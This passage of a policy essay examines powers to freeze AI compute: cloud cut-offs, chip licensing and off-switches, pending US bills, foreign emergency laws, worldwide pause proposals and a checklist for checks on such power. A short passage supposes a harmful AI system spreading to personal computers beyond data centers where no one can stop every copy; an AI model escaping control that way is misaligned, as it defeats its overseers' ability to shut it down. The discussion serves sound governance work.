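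Newsom has since become more favorable to the idea. Stan reports that on 18 September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. The regular checks may be the most useful part, because OpenAI already had an automatic stop on 20 September and a requirement only to have one would have changed nothing that day.

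Some researchers want governments to prepare a wider set of powers. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list what governments would need in order to halt dangerous AI work, up to and including a general pause. They distinguish three capacities:

- Restricting training, for example by limiting how much compute a developer may use for one model.
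- Restricting inference, to prevent misuse of a finished model or stop it from automating AI research.
- Restricting post-training, the further training that gives a finished model new abilities.

Which computing capacity the government needs to control depends on when it acts. Once a dangerous model exists, stopping training runs does little about it, and the government needs to control inference. But a cloud company can't always separate the two, because the same chips can do both.

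Barnett and colleagues also grade how ready each measure is. Controls at the data center, such as switching off chips or limiting the connections between them, get the highest grade, which means they face no technological hurdle. Controls built into the chips and restrictions that rely on software get the lowest, which means they lack even a working prototype. These are preliminary estimates from 2025, but they suggest that a duty like SB 1047's would require cloud companies to do something they already can.

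### Switches in the chip

A switch inside the chip could cut off customers that no cloud company can reach, such as a developer that owns its machines or a buyer of smuggled chips. The simplest design is a license that expires. The chipmaker builds a secure component into each chip, and a licensing authority issues a digitally signed license for a fixed amount of computation or a fixed period. The component checks the signature and tracks how much of the license is left. When the license runs out, the chip stops or slows sharply until its owner loads another. This design is called offline licensing because the owner can load the license from a file, without connecting the chip to the internet.

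The authority cuts an owner off by declining to renew its chips' permits. If permits last 30 days, the chips stop 15 days later on average and 30 at most. Shorter permits would make the cut-off faster, but then a brief fault at the licensing authority could stop chips everywhere, including those in hospitals. An embedded off-switch acts on command and could be much faster, but a chip that never receives the command keeps running, unlike one whose permit expires.

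In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe options besides licensing, including a tamper-proof cap on computation and restricting each chip to a fixed set of partners so that nobody can assemble small groups of chips into a large training cluster. They argue for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs, but concede that the options that require hardware changes are not ready to deploy.

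Any of these designs would apply only to new chips unless the maker could add it to old ones through a software update. This limitation would matter less over time if the number of chips kept growing quickly. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, only about a tenth of the world's AI compute would lack a switch two years after makers started putting one in every new chip, though a developer could still do a great deal with that tenth.

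Nvidia has objected strongly. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hackers and hostile governments could use a hidden off-switch too if they found out how to operate it. He cited the Clipper chip, a telephone-encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to listen in. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Reber also warned that customers would lose trust in American technology. Nvidia had reason to worry about losing business, because a few days earlier China's internet regulator had summoned it to explain suspected backdoors in a chip it sold there.

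The security objection is strongest against a remote off-switch, because one stolen key might let an enemy shut down chips in hospitals, banks and military data centers all at once. The objection is weaker against expiring licenses. A thief with the licensing authority's key could defeat the control by granting permits to people who shouldn't have them, but could not switch off chips that already had valid permits. Attackers could still try to prevent renewals, but longer permits would give owners more time to respond. The objection about lost trust applies to both designs. If buyers abroad moved to other makers' chips to avoid a switch, the United States would lose some of the near monopoly that makes its controls effective.

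Congress is closer to requiring a weaker measure, a way to find out where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism". Under the bill's June 2026 text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip that reveal its location. A seller or the government could use this information to refuse the buyer's next order, but none of these methods would stop the diverted chips from working.

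Even this version met opposition. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in an interview relayed by Newsroom America that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. If his account is accurate, the industry's doubts about the feasibility of location tracking are hard to take at face value, but the account is not evidence either way on whether an off-switch would be safe.

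The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which estimated that it would cost the government about $12 million through 2031. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the Senate Banking chair, had backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that he was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. On 8 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the House text contained the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

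The Commerce Department would then have a year to impose the requirement, though it could in theory act sooner. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, thinks this is far too slow (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Rehman also objects that the version the committee approved in March refers to "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced, and lets the department choose audits instead of location signals.

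### What survives a freeze

A cloud company's freeze does not affect copies of the weights kept elsewhere. Careful developers keep such copies anyway, in case of a fire or a supplier's bankruptcy. Shutdown switches in general have a similar limit, according to Stan's summary of Bloomberg. Large models run in many data centers, which companies design so that no single failure stops the service, and the developer may not control all of them.

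An order to the developer reaches much further, if the developer obeys. Lutnick's letter went only to Anthropic, but the two models also disappeared from the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. To get the same result through the cloud providers, the government would have needed each company's cooperation and a way to identify the models. Freezing compute is therefore most useful against a developer that refuses an order, can't carry it out or has lost control of its system.

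A cloud freeze also leaves a developer's own hardware running, which matters most for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX. A government can order those companies directly to shut it down. If one of them refused, the government would have to enter the building or cut its electricity, which would also stop everything else there.

An openly released model such as Kimi K3 has no single owner who could obey an order. Barnett and colleagues give limits on open release their highest grade for readiness, but such limits work only before a developer publishes the weights.

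Providers under another government's jurisdiction may have no duty to obey the order, and their own government may forbid them to obey it. The November export rule's pressure on foreign data centers works too slowly for an emergency, so the government issuing the order would need agreements with other governments beforehand.

A harmful AI system is hardest to shut down once it has spread beyond data centers. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a system that runs only in data centers. They are unsure whether anyone could stop every copy of a system running on many personal computers, and finding the copies might be effectively impossible. The last resorts they suggest for further research include shutting down parts of the electricity grid, which could easily do more damage than the AI system. They also recommend preparing for failure by giving stock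 markets, power grids and other vital systems their own ways to limit the harm.

### When one provider's freeze is decisive

Even a freeze that works perfectly may not stop a developer with several suppliers. Suppose a developer splits 100 units of compute evenly between training and inference, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. If a provider of 60 units freezes the developer's access, 40 units remain. If the developer puts its paying users first, those 40 units cover 80 percent of inference and leave none for training.

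Suppose it can rent 10 replacement units a month. After one month it has 50 units and can serve all its users again. Getting all 60 replacements takes six months. If each month's units arrive at the end of the month, it does no training for the first two months and then has 10, 20, 30 and 40 units for training in the next four. In total, it loses the equivalent of four full months of training.

The table varies the shares and keeps the other assumptions.

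| Provider's share of compute | Share used for inference | Inference left after the freeze | Training left after the freeze | Months until inference recovers | Months until everything recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 100% | 60% | 0 | 2 |
| 40% | 50% | 100% | 20% | 0 | 4 |
| 60% | 50% | 80% | None | 1 | 6 |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | None | 3 | 8 |
| 60% | 30% | 100% | 14% | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 70% | 57% | None | 3 | 6 |

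A single provider can stop all of this developer's training if it supplies at least as much compute as the developer uses for training. If it supplies more than that, the cut-off also reduces service to users. A provider that supplies 20 percent of the developer's compute can only slow the developer down for a couple of months.

But the developer decides what to give up. It could close its service to users and put its remaining 40 units into training, which would keep 80 percent of the training going. A government that had ordered the freeze to stop a dangerous training run would then have cut off the users but left most of the training running. To be sure of stopping the run, the government would have to find out which machines the run was using and order every provider not to host it.

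The example treats all chips as interchangeable, so training would probably take longer to recover than the table shows. Replacement chips scattered over several data centers may be of little use for training, and moving from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's means adapting software.

The speed of replacement matters as much as the shares. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, so replacing 10 percent of its compute each month would take about 174,000 a month, which no supplier is likely to have spare during a shortage. At 2 units a month, the developer in the first example would need five months to restore inference and two and a half years to restore everything. A start-up that rents 100 chips could replace them within days if another provider accepted it. If every other provider also refused, it would get no replacements, and if it had relied on a single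 supplier, it would have no compute left.

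## Deciding who holds the power, and under what checks

A cloud company acting alone can rarely stop a large developer for long, but someone who could command every provider at once could stop almost any developer within a day, including one that had done nothing dangerous. So it matters a great deal who holds that power and who can overrule them.

### Six possible holders

The speeds below are rough, and they leave out the time it takes to identify the target.

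| Holder | Speed | Likely error | Possible abuse | Conflict of interest | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | Minutes to days | Misreading a customer's work, or the law | Pressing a rival for better terms | Often an investor in the customer, or its competitor | Its own customers |
| Minister or agency, by private letter | Hours | Acting on evidence that no outsider has checked | Punishing a critic | The government may be a customer too | Every company under its jurisdiction |
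| Regulator under a statute, with appeal | Days, or hours for a provisional order | Relying on an outdated definition of danger | A minister overruling the experts | Companies lobby over the rules | The companies that the statute covers |
| Court | Hours to months | Hearing only one side in an urgent case | A competitor bringing a weak case in secret | Usually none | The parties, and those who help them |
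| Several parties who must all sign | As slow as the slowest signer | Failing to act in time | One signer holding out for a favor | Depends on who signs | Whatever the signers control between them |
| International body | Probably weeks | Deadlock | A group of states targeting another | Members have AI companies of their own | The member states, if they comply |

A provider can act on its own machines without anyone's permission. But it sees only the part of a customer's business that runs on them, and a mistake costs it little because its contracts cap what the customer can recover. It may also leave a dangerous job running because the customer pays well. Without outside checks, providers will probably be too quick to cut off small customers and wait too long to cut off large ones.

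A minister can act almost as fast as a provider and may have intelligence that providers lack. But outsiders can't test that intelligence, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the June order against Anthropic before any judge could rule on it. The government may also have its own dispute with the target. When the defense secretary used security powers against Anthropic, his department was a customer disputing contract terms with the company.

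A regulator acting under a statute has to show that certain conditions exist, give reasons and defend them on appeal. The companies it would regulate will try to influence the statute. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model than it is today. Four months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn two models because of a minister's letter, so it had both a legitimate reason and a commercial reason to want such powers limited.

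Judges rarely have a stake in the chip market. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. But a court can act only when somebody brings a case, and it depends on the parties for technical evidence. Circle froze the wallets of 16 unconnected businesses because of a sealed lawsuit, so a judge's involvement does not prevent mistakes if the people affected can't respond.

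Requiring several signatures prevents many wrongful freezes and some justified ones. Suppose each of three signers would approve 90 percent of justified freezes and 20 percent of unjustified ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three would approve 73 percent of the justified freezes and less than 1 percent of the unjustified ones. Three agencies that answer to the same president would make many of the same mistakes, so requiring all three to sign would give much less protection.

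No international body can currently order a data center to shut down. The nearest model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects nuclear sites and can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Those two countries have about 90 percent of the compute for frontier AI, so a similar body could do little without the consent of whichever one hosted the machines.

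These powers would be safer if several holders shared them. For example, a provider could cut off access for up to 72 hours to stop an attack in progress. A regulator could then extend the cutoff by a few weeks if it gave written reasons, and any further extension would need a court's approval. A provider that froze a competitor without good cause would have to convince a regulator within three days that the freeze should continue, and a minister could not keep a company cut off without explaining why.

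### What the bills before Congress would allow

Congress is considering three serious bills on the most advanced AI models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, sets out an emergency power in detail. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the definitions in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the danger must be present or impending. It must also involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries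 out without meaningful human oversight. Trahan has since revised the bill. Under the July text, an emergency would go as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, give the developer all the information behind the order, and show that the evidence supports it.
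3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The secretary can't issue another on the same facts.
4. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding, and the developer can challenge it in the federal trial court in Washington.

The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar one could begin and end within the 45-day provisional period. During that period, the secretary would have to give reasons for the order but would face no independent review, except in court on a claim that the act itself was unconstitutional. The secretary would have to send the order to Congress within three days but would not have to publish it, because the duty to publish covers only final orders. The secretary could also choose the officer who runs the hearing and could ignore the advice of the new under secretary for AI security.

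The bill has better protections against an order that is too broad. The secretary could limit an order to particular users or purposes, and would have to state in it the conditions for ending the restriction. An order would cover modified copies of the model, so a developer could not avoid the order by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have stopped Lutnick's letter, since the Commerce Department could say it was acting on a different ground, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The clause could also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act. That bill would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national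 intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. If Congress passed both bills, Homeland Security might be unable to use this emergency power unless the Kill Switch Act expressly mentioned the FRONTIER Act's procedure.

The FRONTIER Act applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training Kimi K3 probably took about a fifth of that, so the secretary could not use the emergency power against it. The under secretary could raise the threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it as training becomes more efficient.

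Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a licensing regime that would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organizations to check developers' work. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally, and would let the commerce secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Hashim and colleagues,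 the secretary would get that authority almost at once, but most of the act's other measures would not start for 18 months.

All three bills put their main duties on developers, but two of them could affect compute providers. An emergency order under FRONTIER would bind anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer in the restricted activity. The wording resembles the federal rule on injunctions. In 2015 a New York judge held under that rule that an order against a pirate music site also bound Cloudflare, which helps websites handle traffic. A cloud company that kept renting out machines for a suspended training run might also be bound, and face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. It would not have to look for such runs, but it would have to stop helping with any it knew about.

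SAFE would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models improve or limit the "inputs" to their development. Compute is the most obvious input. The limit would apply to the developer, but comparing the developer's figures with its compute providers' bills would be the easiest way to check it.

The bills would let states impose stronger rules. But in September, Senate negotiators had a draft that combined a power to block models with a clause overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If a bill without such a clause passes, a cloud company could face both a federal emergency order and a state duty like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047.

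### Emergency powers in other countries

Australia's critical-infrastructure law covers data storage and processing, and already gives the government emergency power over data centers. During a serious incident, the home affairs minister can authorize officials, for up to 20 days, to order a company to act if it is unwilling or unable to deal with the problem itself. The prime minister and the defense minister must also agree before the country's signals-intelligence agency can take over the response. Requiring more ministers to approve the more intrusive measure is a sensible check that the American bills lack, although all three ministers belong to the same government.

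The British government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. It would bring large data centers under cybersecurity regulation and let the technology secretary direct a regulated company to respond to a threat to national security. Both countries' measures mainly address attacks on infrastructure. They could plausibly apply to an AI system that was breaking into other computers, but much less easily to a training run that might produce a dangerous model. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can instead act against the developer, by asking it to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model and fining it if it refuses.

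### Stopping every chip or none

All six holders would have to choose whom to freeze, and could choose for bad reasons. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggests a general slowdown, which would remove that choice. He would rather begin with liability rules, and offers the slowdown in case they prove too weak. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

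Chipmakers would put a secure component in every industrial AI chip, but not in consumer devices. Once a week, the component would check for digital signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If all three signatures were present, the chip would run for another week, and otherwise it would stop.

Under Buterin's design, anyone who got the week's signatures for one chip could copy them to every other chip, because the signed message would not name a device. The three bodies therefore could not stop one company while keeping another running, whether to punish a critic or spare a friend. An ordinary chip license names the device, so a licensing authority could renew Amazon's chips and let Anthropic's expire.

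Stopping all the world's AI chips would be an imprecise response. Suppose the danger is a single training run at OpenAI, whose research and training used at most about 8 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if the run used all of that, at least about 92 percent of the chips stopped would have nothing to do with the danger. Some would be answering doctors' questions or running other companies' safety tests.

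The harm to bystanders would discourage the signers from abusing the power, but it would also make them hesitate in a real emergency, probably until they had very strong evidence, which may come too late. If the power is selective, officials may instead freeze an unpopular company on weak evidence, because doing so harms everyone else so little.

The signers could still favor someone by choosing when to pause. A pause the week before a company's launch would hurt that company more than a rival that had just released its own model. A country with many older chips, or with factories that left the component out, would gain on everyone else during a pause. Even if compute kept growing tenfold every two years, it would take two years before the signers could stop 90 percent of it, and four years before they could stop 99 percent.

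Requiring three signatures to keep the chips running doesn't prevent a hasty pause, because any one of the three bodies could stop all the chips by withholding its signature. It could use that threat to demand money or political concessions from the whole world. It could also stop the chips by accident. If each body had a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a week's deadline, there would be about a 14 percent chance of at least one accidental pause a year. Letting the chips run on any two signatures would reduce both problems, but it would also take two bodies to start a justified pause.

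### Proposals for a worldwide pause

Other proposals would stop only the largest users. Al Ramiah and colleagues want limits on computation, and cite two figures common in regulatory proposals, 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. A cluster at the cluster limit, averaging 40 percent of its top speed, would reach the training limit in about three days. An expert panel, guided by broad tests of what models can do, would lower the limits as training became more efficient.

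A size limit spares small users, unlike Buterin's weekly signatures. But Al Ramiah and colleagues would also allow "authorized actors" to run clusters above the limit, and whoever authorized them could again favor one developer over another.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes much further. It proposes, as first-draft ideas, halting AI chip production, monitoring existing chips so that they run only low-capability AI, and restricting research that makes AI more efficient. It argues that governments could find the data centers that matter because training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. It estimates that even 10,000 chips hidden in a mountain and powered by diesel generators would need about one tank truck of fuel a day.

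The proposals differ greatly in how they handle the problem of who decides. If nearly every developer has to stop, the authorities have few chances to favor some over others. But they would have to inspect data centers everywhere, decide which research was illegal, and act against countries that refused to join.

### Would controlling compute be a danger in itself?

Critics of worldwide control argue that it could create a tyranny. To work, the regime would have to be strict enough to stop powerful governments from breaking the rules. A treaty as strong as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would not be enough, since that treaty did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. Whoever ran the regime would have great power because its methods would be harsh and much of the economy would depend on what it controlled. With many democracies weakening, rulers might use that power to make their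 own position permanent. The result could be at least as bad as the catastrophe the regime was meant to prevent, so slowing AI down may not be the cautious choice.

The critics also reject the comparison with uranium, which governments already control. In large quantities, uranium is useful mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. An AI chip can run a medical service, a translation tool or a program that attacks computers, and an inspector can't tell which without learning something about the user's work. The critics know of no technical method for identifying dangerous uses without intruding on everyone else's privacy. They accept narrower measures, including some export controls and customer checks, but think the risk grows as controls become more severe.

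One reply is that AI chips are highly specialized. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025, needs a data center's power and cooling, and runs AI tens to thousands of times faster than an ordinary processor. Governments could monitor such chips with little effect on home computers. This is a good answer to fears about laptops, but it doesn't settle the uranium objection, because people rely on these same chips when they use AI for every kind of work.

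Supporters can also reply that a few companies and the US government already control most compute, so a statute or treaty could limit a power that exists anyway.

That reply is only partly convincing. Rival companies and governments share this power today, so a developer that one of them refuses can often turn to another. A worldwide regime would remove those alternatives.

Delay makes the problem harder for both sides, because as smaller clusters become enough to train a dangerous model, a regime has to watch more people to achieve the same result. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that plans which start later would restrict personal freedom more. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against a permanent regime that has to keep lowering its limits, and weaker against a short pause that covers a few dozen sites and ends on a fixed date.

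### A duty to serve and a duty to cut off

Railways and telephone companies have long had to serve every paying customer on equal terms, because customers had few alternatives and the companies could ruin a business by refusing it. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator wants similar rules for cloud providers. It cites a finding by the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, that the largest cloud providers gave priority for scarce chips to companies they had invested in, ahead of smaller start-ups. It also notes that moving data into a cloud is free but moving it out can cost thousands of dollars.

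The paper proposes neutrality rules, a legal separation between cloud companies and their other businesses, and a right for customers to move their data. It also proposes know-your-customer checks, so its position is evidently that a cloud company can treat customers equally and still turn some away.

The two duties are compatible if the law lists the grounds for refusal. An electricity company must supply a house, but it can disconnect dangerous wiring. The law could likewise require a cloud company to serve every lawful customer unless a court or regulator ordered otherwise, the customer had not paid, or the customer's computing job was harming someone. Such a neutrality rule would probably prevent a provider from ending a competitor's lease on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, as SpaceX will soon be able to do with Anthropic.

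If a provider could be sued both for refusing an innocent customer and for serving a dangerous one, it would need legal protection when it acted reasonably in an emergency. Circle has asked for the same protection for stablecoin issuers. Neutrality is also hard to apply when there aren't enough chips for everyone, because the law then has to set who gets them first, and whoever writes that rule decides which developers grow.

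Making it easy to switch providers would help a wrongly frozen company restore its service, but it would also help a dangerous one escape the freeze. Since most automatic alarms would be false, easier switching would probably help many more innocent customers than guilty ones. An order that bound every provider would still stop the guilty ones.

### Countries that depend on other countries' machines

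Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted 32 countries with data centers specialized for AI in 2025. The other 160 or so have none of these data centers to shut down, and their companies and hospitals depend on decisions made abroad. A country that has one may not control it if a foreign company runs the machines.

In April 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, promised European customers that the company would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. He said Microsoft would write this promise into its contracts with European governments, keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, and arrange for European partners to keep services running if it lost in court.

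Microsoft's promise to sue does not commit it to disobeying an order, and a lawsuit may be too slow. The promise also would not have helped the European customers who lost Fable 5 on Microsoft's cloud in June, because that order went to Anthropic. The backup code and the European partners may be more useful than the promise, since they could work even after Microsoft lost in court.

The EU has since made it easier to leave a cloud provider. Its Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, lets customers switch with no more than two months' notice and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. In October 2025 the European Commission also published a framework for scoring cloud companies on sovereignty, including their exposure to foreign law. It used the framework in a tender worth up to €180 million, about the price of five days of Anthropic's original lease from SpaceX.

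A European cloud company would protect its customers from an American order for Microsoft to cut off service. It would probably still use Nvidia's chips, though, so the United States could block it from buying the next generation. Europe could retaliate by withholding ASML's chip-printing machines, but that would hurt European buyers of chips too.

### A checklist for any freeze power

Nine conditions can help a reader judge a power to cut off compute, whoever holds it:

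1. **Named authority.** The order identifies the law or contract term that allows it, and the person who decided.
2. **Stated trigger.** A rule written beforehand says what must have happened.
3. **Written reasons.** They are specific enough for the target to answer.
4. **Narrowest target.** The order stops one job or model if that is enough to remove the danger.
5. **Time limit.** The freeze ends on a set date unless somebody justifies it again.
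6. **Data preserved.** The customer's weights and records survive until any appeal is over.
7. **Independent review.** Someone with no stake in the decision can reverse it quickly.
8. **Publication.** The public can read the order, with secrets removed, and count how often the holder uses the power.
9. **Compensation.** An innocent target can recover its losses.

An emergency can justify delaying some of these checks. Explanation and review of the decision can follow within days, and publication and compensation can come later. The authority, trigger, target, time limit and preservation of data have to be settled when the freeze begins.

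| Case | Conditions it met | Conditions it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Parler | Contract term, reasons, a judge's review | A narrow target and an end date |
| Microsoft and the Israeli unit | Stated rule, narrow target, public explanation | Independent review |
| Microsoft and the court's prosecutor | A known trigger, US sanctions | A clear account of who decided |
| Microsoft and Nayara | Access to a court, which the company used | A law that required the cut-off, and prior notice |
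| Google and Railway | Reversal of the mistake | A valid trigger, and a right to lost revenue under the standard terms |
| June order to Anthropic | Named authority and named models | Published reasons, an end date, review before it ended |
| Hegseth's announcement | Publication, and later a court's review | Legal authority and a narrow target |
| Tether's freezes | A public record of each block | Published reasons and a route of appeal |
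| Circle's 16 wallets | A court's authority | A chance for the owners to object |
| November chip rule | Published text, stated threshold, 90 days' warning | An appeal for the tenant that loses its machines |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act meets the first five conditions better than any of these cases. It provides for review and publication, but only once an order is final. Its emergency section does not require data to be preserved or provide compensation for a developer that the secretary stops by mistake.

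Compensation is the hardest condition to meet, because a large developer could lose billions of dollars and officials might hesitate to act for fear of the bill. A government could limit the cost by paying only when a court found the order unjustified, and by covering only direct losses, such as rent on idle chips. The frozen company's customers would still bear much of the harm.
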